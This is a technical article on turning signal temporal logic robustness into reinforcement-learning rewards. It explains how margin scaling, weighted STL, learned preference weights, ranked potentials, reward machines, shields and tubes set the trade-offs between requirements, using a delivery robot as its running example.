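A weighted sum cannot select some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose a trajectory C has a clearance margin of 0.3 m and a speed margin of 0.3 m/s, with the same goal margin as A and B. With weights w on clearance and 1 − w on speed, the two terms sum to 0.5 − 0.3w for A, 0.1 + 0.5w for B and 0.3 for C. A beats C when w is below 0.67 and B beats C when w is above 0.4, so at least one of them beats C at every w. Taking the minimum of the scaled margins instead, with scales of 0.3 m for clearance, 0.3 m/s for speed and 0.3 m for the goal, puts C first. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) describes the same limitation in structural design, where no combination of weights recovers some of the best compromises.

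The minimum is harder to optimize, however, because its gradient jumps when a different predicate becomes the lowest. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) report in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that fixed Chebyshev rewards often make deep reinforcement learning unstable. They instead use a smooth approximation that moves closer to the exact version when the goals do not conflict.

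### How much of one margin makes up for another

When robustness is the minimum over predicates, only the binding predicate, the one with the smallest scaled margin, affects the robustness value, so larger margins elsewhere can't make up for a loss in that one. The scales determine where the binding predicate changes. Lin and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, the weighted terms are all equal at the optimum, so the best trajectory has margins in the same proportions as the scales.

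For the delivery robot, scales of 1 m, 1 m/s and 1 m led to a best trajectory that stays at least 1.0 m from obstacles and goes no faster than 1.0 m/s. With the same formula but the tolerances of 1 m, 0.2 m/s and 0.5 m as scales, the best trajectory still stops exactly at the goal, but it must stay at least 1.5 m from obstacles and can reach 1.3 m/s.

In a plain sum, h₁/s₁ + … + hₙ/sₙ, margins trade off at a constant rate, so a gain of δs₂/s₁ in the second margin always offsets a loss of δ in the first. If the scales are 1 m for clearance and 1 m/s for speed, moving from A to B gains 0.4 m of clearance and loses 0.4 m/s of speed margin, so both trajectories score 1.0. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the compromises lie on a straight line and an equally weighted sum gives them all the same score.

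With tanh, the sum is tanh(h₁/s₁) + … + tanh(hₙ/sₙ), and a small change in hᵢ counts with weight

(1/sᵢ) sech²(hᵢ/sᵢ)

This weight falls as the margin grows, so the amount of one margin needed to offset a loss in another depends on the trajectory. The table uses the tolerances as scales. Its last two columns show the extra speed margin needed to offset a 1 cm loss of clearance, based on the slope at each trajectory.

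| | Score of A | Score of B | Exchange at A | Exchange at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.50 | no amount is enough | none needed |
| Plain sum | 3.30 | 1.70 | 0.2 cm/s | 0.2 cm/s |
| Sum of tanh terms | 1.72 | 1.54 | 7.2 cm/s | 0.18 cm/s |

With tanh, a centimetre of clearance is worth about 40 times as much speed margin at A as at B. A's speed margin is already 2.5 tolerances, where tanh is nearly flat, so adding to it increases the reward very little.

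The minimum and the sums also rank the trajectories in opposite orders, because a small scale has opposite effects on them. Dividing A's speed margin by the tolerance of 0.2 m/s gives a large number, which raises A's score in a sum. Under the minimum, A's clearance decides the score instead. Shrinking a scale therefore increases a requirement's influence in a sum, but reduces it under the minimum whenever every requirement holds.

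Limits also affect the ranking. If the designer caps each normalized margin at 0.5 before adding, A loses most of the credit for its low speed. A's total falls to 1.2 and B's to 1.5, so B now ranks first.

### Why the choice is easy to miss

The written formula does not specify these trade-off rates. Changing one positive scale to another never changes whether a given trajectory satisfies the formula, so a test suite that checks only satisfaction will give the same result for both. For example, Qian and Mitsch's agent with an emphasis on speed had the same safety formula as the agents it was compared with.

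Mathematical work on combining objectives also often leaves the scaling unspecified. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) notes that the combining functions are "naturally sensitive to the scales of the objectives" and that practitioners commonly normalize first. It then assumes that any normalization is already part of the function. This simplifies the theory, but an experimental paper that does the same fails to report the priorities its agent learned.

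Robustness values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the scales match. If one paper used tolerances and reported 0.50 for B, and another used ranges and reported 0.10 for A, a reader might conclude that B's driving is five times as robust, even though the difference comes only from the scales.

### Weighted signal temporal logic

Weighted STL puts the priorities into the formula. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, who had earlier proposed the arithmetic-geometric mean, attach positive weights to the operators:

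φ ::= true | h(x) ≥ 0 | not φ | andᵖ(φ₁, …, φₙ) | eventuallyʷ[a, b] φ | alwaysʷ[a, b] φ

Here p assigns a weight to each part of an "and", and w assigns a weight to each moment of a time interval. "Or" is defined using "and" and "not". The weights do not affect whether a trajectory satisfies the formula.

They do affect the robustness. Write rᵢ for the robustness of part i, and p̄ᵢ for its weight divided by the sum of the weights. In the weighted version of ordinary robustness, "and" takes the minimum and "or" the maximum of these terms:

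| | Part satisfied, rᵢ > 0 | Part violated, rᵢ < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" | (1 − p̄ᵢ)rᵢ | p̄ᵢrᵢ |
| "Or" | p̄ᵢrᵢ | (1 − p̄ᵢ)rᵢ |

The factors are always positive, so the score stays sound. They change with the sign of the margin because the minimum tends to come from small positive margins and large negative ones. An important part of an "and" therefore gets the smaller factor when it holds and the larger one when it fails.

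In an example from Mehdipour and colleagues, a signal S must stay at or above 1 from time 1 to 6 and at or below 3 from time 2 to 5. The first part has weight 4 and the second has weight 2, which normalize to 2/3 and 1/3. If a signal satisfies both parts by 0.25, the score is

min(1/3 × 0.25, 2/3 × 0.25) = 0.083

and the first part sets it. If a signal violates both by 0.25, the score is

min(2/3 × −0.25, 1/3 × −0.25) = −0.167

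and the first part sets it again. Ordinary robustness would be 0.25 and −0.25, with the two parts tied.

If the delivery robot's speed and goal requirements each have a weight of 1, A ranks first with margins measured in metres and seconds as long as the weight on clearance is below 3. When that weight is 4, the weighting multiplies clearance margins by 1/3 and the others by 5/6, so B ranks first with a score of 0.083 to A's 0.067.

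If the speed limit is in km/h, however, B already ranks first with equal weights. Weighted STL still depends on units, and "clearance is twice as important as speed" has no fixed meaning until the designer normalizes the margins.

Weights are most useful when a robot cannot meet every requirement. In another example from the same paper, a car must reach a goal, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked area, but the blocked area covers its lane. The car can drive through the area or leave the lane, and both violate the formula. Soundness doesn't determine which violation scores higher. With a weighted version of the arithmetic-geometric mean, the two routes score the same when staying in the lane and avoiding the area have equal weight, and leaving the lane scores higher when avoiding the area has more weight.

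Later work uses a simpler rule, in which "and" takes the minimum of wᵢrᵢ whatever the sign of rᵢ. Setting wᵢ = 1/sᵢ then gives the normalized robustness of the previous sections. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weights of nested operators reduce to one multiplier for each predicate at each moment, equal to the product of all the weights on the path to that predicate in the formula.

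Whether the weights can produce a given complete ranking of several trajectories is a stricter test than whether they can choose a given winner. With two predicates joined by "and", at a single moment, only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking, and any two trajectories can swap places at most once as that ratio grows. Four trajectories form six pairs, so there are at most six swaps, and the weights can produce at most seven of the 24 possible orders.

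Rewriting the formula without changing its true-or-false meaning can remove this limit. Karagulle and colleagues replace φ with "φ or φ" and give each copy its own weights. All 24 priority orders of the four signals in their example then become possible. Writing "φ and φ" adds just as many weights but no new orders.

### Learning the weights from people

People may find it easier to say which of two trajectories they prefer than to put a number on a priority. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) tested a method based on such preferences with eight participants and two simulated driving scenes, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. In each scene, participants compared 50 pairs of trajectories that all obeyed the traffic rule. The method tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the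 set that most often gave the preferred trajectory the higher score.

The table shows how often each method correctly predicted choices outside its training data. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the probability of each choice from a weighted sum of features, and the support vector machine learns a boundary between preferred and rejected trajectories.

| | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
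| Weighted STL | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The differences are small for a sample of eight people. Weighted STL had a clearer advantage when the stop-sign test paired a lawful trajectory with an unlawful one. After training on one participant's choices between lawful trajectories, the Bradley-Terry model favoured the lawful trajectory in 40% of these pairs and the support vector machine in 31%. Weighted STL favoured it in every pair, and would with any weights, because it is sound. When the training data also included such pairs, the other two methods improved to 87% and 100% respectively, but neither guarantees that it will favour the lawful trajectory.

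In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) replace random sampling with an exact method. Taking logarithms turns products of weights and margins into sums, which standard solvers for mixed-integer linear programs can handle. They learned weights from the finishing orders of three Formula 1 races at Monza and used them to predict the 2025 race there. Their formula combined five requirements, which covered laps completed, starting position, gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. With all cars included, the exact method ordered 85.3% of pairs correctly, compared with an average of 78.8% for random sampling. Without the cars that failed to start or finish, it was slightly less accurate than random sampling, at 81.7% compared with 82.5%.

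The learned priorities depended on which cars were in the data. Starting position had the highest priority when Karagulle and colleagues left out cars that did not finish, and lap times had the highest priority when they included them. Because the weights are learned from examples, a designer who changes the examples may get different priorities.

Scaling affects learned weights too. For the races, Karagulle and colleagues first mapped every signal and its threshold to the range from 0 to 1, because the signals differed by orders of magnitude. Their method starts from weights sampled uniformly within bounds and penalizes large ones, so it is unlikely to find a ratio of 1,000 to 1 between two weights, even though weights could in principle compensate for any difference in scale.

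Scaling affects priorities more directly in the method of Puranic and colleagues, which learns them from demonstrations alone. For each demonstration, their algorithm draws an arrow from each requirement to every other one that scored clearly lower. It averages the arrows over all demonstrations and cancels opposing ones. A requirement's weight is the number of requirements minus the number that rank above it.

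Suppose trajectory A is the only demonstration. With ranges as scales, its normalized margins are 0.60 for the goal, 0.33 for speed and 0.10 for clearance, so the weights are 3, 2 and 1. With tolerances as scales, speed has the largest margin, 2.5, and gets the weight of 3, so the algorithm would infer a different first priority from the same demonstration. It also assumes that people leave the largest margins on the requirements they care about most, but a driver may leave a small margin on a requirement only because it is hard to meet.

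### Do explicit weights bring back hand-tuning?

Li and colleagues listed the absence of weights as an advantage of robustness over a hand-written reward. On this view, adding weights to the formula removes much of the reason for using the logic, because the designer would again be adjusting numbers until the agent behaved well.

If a reward leaves out explicit weights, the choice of units still determines how the requirements trade off against each other. No choice of units is neutral, because scales can make any compromise that satisfies the requirements optimal. Writing the weights down lets other people check this choice without adding a new decision.

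The objection is stronger against the full weighted logic. An "always" requirement over 20 seconds, sampled once a second, can have 21 weights, and few designers could justify each of them. Karagulle and colleagues say in the driving study that end users find such weights hard to interpret. One scale per predicate lets the designer make the choices that the units would otherwise determine. Further weights are worth adding only when the designer has a reason, such as preferring an early delivery to a late one.

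Weights are also less risky in a sound minimum than in a hand-written sum. A badly chosen weight in the sum can make a violation score higher than a success. For single trajectories, a badly chosen scale in the minimum can only change the order among successes and the order among failures. However, scales cannot give one requirement strict priority over another, which needs a different kind of reward.

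### Checks for the designer

Several checks can show what priorities a reward sets, and most need no training. The first is to score a fixed set of recorded trajectories, convert one signal to another unit, and score them again. If the trajectories' order changes, the reward depends on the units. The raw minimum fails this test on A and B. A normalized reward should pass whether or not its scales are sensible, unless someone has hard-coded a scale and forgotten to convert it.

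During training, the designer can log which predicate binds in each episode and when. If the goal predicate binds in 99% of episodes, the agent gets almost no information about clearance or speed. That may be fine if the agent easily meets both requirements, but the goal margin may also be small by nature, like the gear margin that kept a car's speed from affecting the robustness in the falsification tests. A sum has no binding predicate, so the designer can instead log the weight of each term, such as (1/sᵢ) sech²(hᵢ/sᵢ).

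Doubling and halving each scale in turn shows how much the ranking depends on its exact value. With the robot's ranges as scales, A ranks first, but doubling the clearance scale or halving the speed scale puts B first. With the tolerances as scales, B stays first under all six changes. A designer who knows the tolerances only to within a factor of two can therefore rely on that ranking as long as only one of them is wrong, but halving the clearance tolerance and doubling the speed tolerance together would put A first. This test only rescores old trajectories, which takes seconds. Finding out whether the agent would learn to behave differently requires retraining it.

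Finally, the designer can report the satisfaction rate and the raw margins separately, along with the scales. For a given set of trajectories, the satisfaction rate does not depend on the scales. Raw margins in metres and metres per second let readers apply their own priorities. Over many runs, the lowest margins are worth reporting as well as the averages, because a high average can hide a few runs that barely satisfied a requirement.

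## Rewards that avoid comparing margins

No choice of positive scales gives one requirement strict priority over another, and weighted STL only makes the trade-offs between requirements explicit. In falsification, the bandit and ranking methods avoid comparing margins, but neither assigns a trajectory a fixed reward. For learning agents, researchers have tried ranking the requirements, rewarding steps through an automaton, and removing the formula from the reward. Each approach removes a comparison but still requires the designer to choose a number elsewhere.

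### Ranking the requirements

*From STL Rulebooks to Rewards* (Aguilar, Berducci and colleagues, 2021) starts from a rulebook, a set of requirements partially ordered by importance. In its main example, a cart balancing a pole has to reach a target on the far side of a low obstacle. The pole must never fall or hit the obstacle, and the cart must never leave the track. These safety requirements come first, reaching the target second, and keeping the pole comfortably upright last. The order matters because an upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the cart has to tilt it to get past.

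Each requirement contains a single predicate and gets its own score at every step. Below, ρ is the predicate's current margin.

| Requirement | Form | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | always | 0 if it holds, −1 if it fails |
| Target | eventually, and from then on always | 1 at the target, otherwise 1 + ρ − ρ × (rate of approach) |
| Comfort | again and again | ρ if positive, otherwise 0 |

The rate of approach is how fast the target margin is growing, or zero if it is shrinking. With ρ = −0.5 and a rate of 0.4, the target score is 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The reward combines the scores, and each requirement's weight depends on how well the more important ones currently hold.

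Margins still need bounded ranges, so Aguilar and colleagues assume that every predicate's function and its rate of change lie between −1 and 1. Without this assumption, a change of units would alter every score except the safety scores, which depend only on signs. The comfort score also rewards surplus margin, so a pole that is more upright than necessary scores higher.

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, revised the method and removed the payment for surplus. If l is the lowest value that a predicate's function f can take, the score for a target or comfort requirement is

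c = 1 − min(0, f)/l

which is 1 when the requirement holds and 0 at the worst possible violation. A safety requirement scores 1 or 0. They multiply each score by the scores of all the more important requirements and add the results. With one safety score S, one target score T and comfort scores C₁ to Cₙ, the total is

Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + … + Cₙ)

They call Ψ a potential. At each step, the agent receives the change in Ψ, plus a base reward of 1 whenever the target requirement holds.

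For the delivery robot, suppose that clearance is the safety requirement, the goal is the target and the speed limit is a comfort requirement. Trajectories A and B meet the clearance and speed requirements throughout, so the reward does not compare 0.2 m with 0.1 m/s. Safety also has strict priority in the potential Ψ, which is 0 after a collision and at least 1 otherwise, whatever the other scores are.

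The order between target and comfort is not strict, so the reward again trades metres against metres per second, at a rate that depends on the assumed ranges. Suppose the robot starts 20 m from its goal, which gives l = −19.5 m for the goal, and has a top speed of 2 m/s, which gives l = −0.5 m/s for speed. At 10.25 m from the goal and within the speed limit, Ψ = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. If the robot drives at 1.75 m/s, its speed score falls to 0.5 and Ψ to 1.75, and it has to be 3.25 m closer to the goal to bring Ψ back to 2. If the designer had assumed a top speed of 4.5 m/s, it would have to be only 0.42 m closer.

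The number of comfort requirements also affects Ψ. With five, a robot halfway to its target with perfect comfort has Ψ = 4, while one at the target with the worst possible comfort has Ψ = 2.

Berducci and colleagues prove that adding the changes in Ψ does not alter which policies are best. The changes sum to the final potential minus the initial one, much like the changes in robustness that Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use. The result therefore holds only if every episode ends with the same potential, which designers usually ensure by setting the final potential to zero. The ranges can then affect only how quickly the agent learns. But the priority for comfort also disappears from the objective, because the base reward counts only the target.

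The proof also assumes no discounting, but most of the training runs used a discount factor of 0.99. If they used the formula as printed, the agent in effect also received 1% of the current potential at every step. Comfort would then be part of the objective, and the ranges could affect which policy is best.

A score with a truly strict order is easy to write. To evaluate trained agents, Berducci and colleagues use

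F = (1 if safe) + ½ (1 if the target is met) + ¼ (share of time in comfort)

A safe episode always scores at least 1, and an unsafe one at most 0.75. F does not use margins, so it needs no ranges, and A and B tie at 1.75 if they count as equally comfortable. However, an agent trained with F as its reward would get no extra reward for moving closer to a target it had not yet reached.

### What the ranking achieved

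In a revised version of their paper, Aguilar and colleagues compared the potential with five other rewards on five simulated tasks. The first was the robustness of the whole formula, given at the end of the episode as Li and colleagues had done. The second was the robustness of a short sliding window, given at each step as in Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's method. The third and fourth were weighted sums, one with equal weights and one with the largest weight on safety and the smallest on comfort. The fifth was the hand-written reward for each task. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent stayed safe and reached its target.

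| | Whole-episode robustness | Windowed robustness | Sum, equal weights | Sum, safety weighted most | Hand-written | Ranked potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 32% | 0% | 69% | 75% | 74% | 73% |
| Following another car | 12% | 0% | 73% | 81% | 97% | 99% |
| Lunar lander | 0% | 49% | 91% | 91% | 72% | 91% |
| Two-legged walker | 45% | 0% | 40% | 43% | 99% | 96% |
| Walker on rough ground | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 29% | 85% |

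On the last four tasks, the agents trained on whole-episode robustness stayed safe in 92% to 98% of episodes, so they had mostly learned to avoid accidents without finishing the task. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to masking, and say that one requirement can hide the others even after adequate normalization. Late feedback may also have held these agents back, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because agents trained on windowed robustness, which gives feedback more often, safely reached the target only in the lunar lander task. The weighted sums are a closer comparison to the potential, and both did about as well as it did on two tasks but far worse on both walkers.

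The trade-off between requirements of equal rank still depends on their scales. In the driving task, the comfort requirements include staying above a minimum speed and below a maximum. Adding the comfort terms raised the share of time below the maximum from 36% to 99%, but lowered the share above the minimum from 89% to 48%. The reward adds the scores for the two limits, along with three others, so the ranking does not determine how they trade off.

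The agent also loses some guidance. A safety score of 1 or 0 doesn't change as the robot approaches an obstacle, so the agent has to learn from collisions or from their effect on its estimates of future reward. Because the target score multiplies the comfort scores, comfort has very little effect on the reward while the agent is far from its target.

### Paying for steps through an automaton

An automaton can track progress through a task based only on which predicates hold. Bozkurt and colleagues build one from an STL formula and use it as a reward machine, which keeps track of the stage of the task and sets the reward accordingly. Their automaton has a finite set of locations and a clock, and it can split into copies that must all succeed.

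In one example, a robot must eventually enter the region between positions 3 and 5, and from then on return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. The automaton starts in a waiting location. The agent decides when to move it to a second location, in effect guessing that the robot will meet the return rule from then on. If the robot then leaves the region, the automaton splits into two copies. One stays in the second location to detect later departures. The other starts a clock at zero and moves to a success location if the robot gets back in time, or to a failure location if it does not.

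The second location and the success location are "accepting". The machine gives a reward of r, a number between 0 and 1, when all the copies are in accepting locations, and a proportion of r when only some are. In the simplest version, each copy moves according to whether the robot is inside the region. The reward in this version doesn't depend on the size of the margin, so it stays the same if the designer changes units or doubles or cubes a predicate's function.

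The other version uses the size of the margin by imagining some error in the observation. It converts a margin z into a probability h(z) that the predicate holds, which in the example is

h(z) = 0.5 + z, limited to the range from 0 to 1

At position 3.1 the margin is 0.1, so the predicate holds with probability 0.6. If all the automaton's weight was in the second location, 60% stays there and 40% takes the branch for when the predicate fails. That 40% splits equally between the two copies, which leaves 80% in the second location and 20% under the clock. With r = 0.1, the reward is 0.08, versus 0.1 in the discrete version.

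The reward no longer takes a minimum over predicates, but h reintroduces a scale. A speed margin of 0.1 m/s would give a probability of 0.6, while the same margin written as 0.36 km/h would give 0.86. If position were in centimetres, a margin of 10 would give a probability of 1, and the two versions would behave almost identically. The width of h represents the size of the error the designer expects, so the designer can set it like the tolerances discussed earlier.

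The value of r is another choice. In the theory, future rewards are multiplied by 1 − r at each step in an accepting location and by 1 − r² at each step elsewhere, so that the largest possible return is 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with a return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But a lower return does not necessarily mean that the agent sometimes fails. With r = 0.1, spending 50 steps in non-accepting locations lowers the best possible return to about 0.61, even if the agent then satisfies the formula.

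### Discrete steps and robustness-aware steps

The experiments used five simulated systems: the cart with a pole, two robot arms that move a fingertip, an arm with a gripper, and a robotic hand. In each, the formula applied to one horizontal position x. The easier task was to take x above 3 and later below −3, while keeping it between −6 and 6 throughout. The harder task also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of every visit to either outer region.

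For comparison, Bozkurt and colleagues trained agents on the robustness of the trajectory so far. Some saw the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and others had a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. Each method had 400,000 training steps and five runs.

On the easier task, agents trained with either version of the reward machine quickly reached a 100% satisfaction rate. Agents trained on robustness did worse except on the arm with a gripper, where they were competitive. On the harder task, the robustness agents fell well behind, while the reward machine agents stayed at or near the best possible rate. Memory may explain this result as much as the reward does, because the agent can also observe the reward machine's current stage and clocks.

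The two reward machines are easier to compare. Their satisfaction rates were generally close, but the robustness-aware one usually reached higher robustness. The highest possible robustness is 1.5, for an agent that turns around at 4.5 and −4.5, halfway between the edge of each outer region and the safety limit.

The shape of h helps explain the difference. In these experiments, a step towards acceptance starts to count at the edge of an outer region and counts fully one unit inside it. A step towards failure starts to count one unit before the safety limit. An agent that turns between 4 and 5 therefore gets full credit, with a robustness of at least 1, and gains nothing by aiming for a robustness of 1.5. At 5.5, each step moves half of what remains in the safe part of the automaton to failure. The method thus works like a cap on surplus margin, with a limit of one unit chosen by the designer.

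These tests do not show how the robustness-aware version performs with mismatched units, because every predicate used the same signal. Bozkurt and colleagues had also rescaled that signal for each system so that the same thresholds were within reach. Reachable thresholds matter because neither version rewards the agent for approaching an outer region from outside. An agent at x = 2 gets no more reward than one at x = 0, and must first cross the boundary by exploring.

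The April 2026 paper *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* leaves more to the designer, who draws the reward machine, uses STL formulas to trigger its transitions, and sets the reward for each transition by hand. A transition can require robustness above some threshold β. Setting β = 0 is close to checking whether the formula holds, but any other threshold is in the formula's units.

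This works well when the stages are clear. In a 12 × 12 grid world where an agent had to pick up a key and open a door, five agents trained with the machine finished in 27 steps on average. Five trained on the usual reward averaged 926 steps because most of them ran out of time.

Hand-set rewards can also leave an agent stuck in a behavior that earns less than it could. In one task, a cart with a pole had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. It earned 1 per step for staying upright, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents stayed near A and collected about 800 per episode, although going on to B would have earned about 3,000. When a second machine was added to end the episode if the cart had stayed on the left for 300 steps, all ten training runs reached about 3,000.

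One driving task penalized tailgating, slow driving and staying out of the right lane. Changing the lane penalty changed how often the car kept right. The machine removed the need to compare distances with speeds, but the designer still set the same priorities through the rewards.

### Keeping the formula out of the reward

The designer can instead impose requirements as constraints and use the reward for something else. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) turns the safety requirements in the ranked potential into constraints and keeps the potential for the target and comfort requirements, whose scores must still be divided by a largest violation.

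Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, move the whole STL formula into a constraint and enforce it during and after training. The agent proposes an action, and a program called a shield corrects it if the robot might otherwise miss a deadline. The reward covers only the agent's main job, such as monitoring an area.

The shield calculates how much time the robot has to spare. For a single target, this is

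b = time left − worst-case distance / (top speed − largest disturbance)

Suppose a robot has 40 seconds to reach a charger that is 20 m away and can move away at up to 0.2 m/s. The worst-case distance is 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 28 m. If the robot can drive at 1.5 m/s and disturbances can slow it by 0.5 m/s, it needs 28 seconds and has 12 to spare. With several targets, the shield plans an order of visits, calculates the spare time for each in a similar way, and takes the smallest.

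That minimum compares only values in seconds. The robot's own speed determines the conversion from metres, so changing the units has no effect, and the designer does not have to decide how many metres should count as one second. The method requires known limits on the speeds and disturbances. It also requires every task to consist of reaching places in time. A limit on battery temperature, for example, would need a different calculation.

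A numerical choice comes back when the robot cannot keep to the schedule. At each step, the shield looks for the correction u that minimizes

‖u‖² + K × ε

where ε ≥ 0 is the amount by which it relaxes the constraint and K is a weight. If K is too small, the shield may accept a delay to avoid a large correction, so Yüksel and colleagues call for a "sufficiently large" value. What counts as large depends on units. Writing velocities in km/h instead of m/s multiplies ‖u‖² by about 13 and leaves ε unchanged, so K has to grow by the same factor to have the same effect.

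Yüksel and colleagues prove that the robot's time to spare never falls below −ε/γ, where γ sets how quickly the shield lets the robot use it up. With ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the robot would be at most 2 time steps late. But the shield sets ε while running, so the designer does not know this limit in advance.

In the first test, a robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps. It did so in 99.56% of training episodes. In the second, it had to stay with each of two randomly moving targets for 10 steps within set periods and visit a charger regularly. It succeeded in 95.2% of episodes. The failures were mainly late arrivals.

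The agents earned less task reward than one trained without the formula, and least in the second test, because they spent time on the required visits. They got no reward for satisfying the formula, so the learned policy has no direct incentive to meet the deadlines and might not meet them without the shield.

### Following a tube

Jagabathula and colleagues replace the formula with the moving tube described earlier, and any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. The agent observes the time as well as its state, and its reward depends on where it is in the tube at that moment. The agent does not need to remember the past or compare the margins of different predicates.

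A circular tube defined the reward for a wheeled robot that had to visit two regions on schedule and avoid two obstacles. The reward was the tube's radius minus the robot's distance from the centre, times a single gain. Both terms are in metres, so their units don't conflict, and the gain only rescales the whole reward.

The comparison between margins returns in the cart-pole task. The cart had to swing its pole up within 5 seconds, keep it within 15° of vertical, and stay between 4 and 5 m from 10 to 12 seconds and between −4 and −3 m from 18 to 20 seconds. The tube for this task was a box, so the reward was the sum over dimensions described earlier, with a separate gain for each dimension.

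Those gains scale the distances in each dimension. In the earlier example, the pole's margin of 0.25 radians outweighed a cart 0.2 m outside. In degrees, the same margin is about 14, enough to offset a cart 14 m outside. Dividing each distance by half the tube's width would remove the units and make each dimension's reward 1 at the centre. A given error would then reduce the reward more in a narrower tube, so the widths would determine how much each dimension's errors count.

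The tube also commits the agent to one way of doing the task. In a third test, a spacecraft had to reach either of two separate regions between 7 and 8 seconds. A single box that guarantees this at a given moment has to lie inside one of the regions, so the region has to be chosen before training. Leaving the tube lowers the reward, even if the other region is easier to reach and the trajectory still satisfies the formula.
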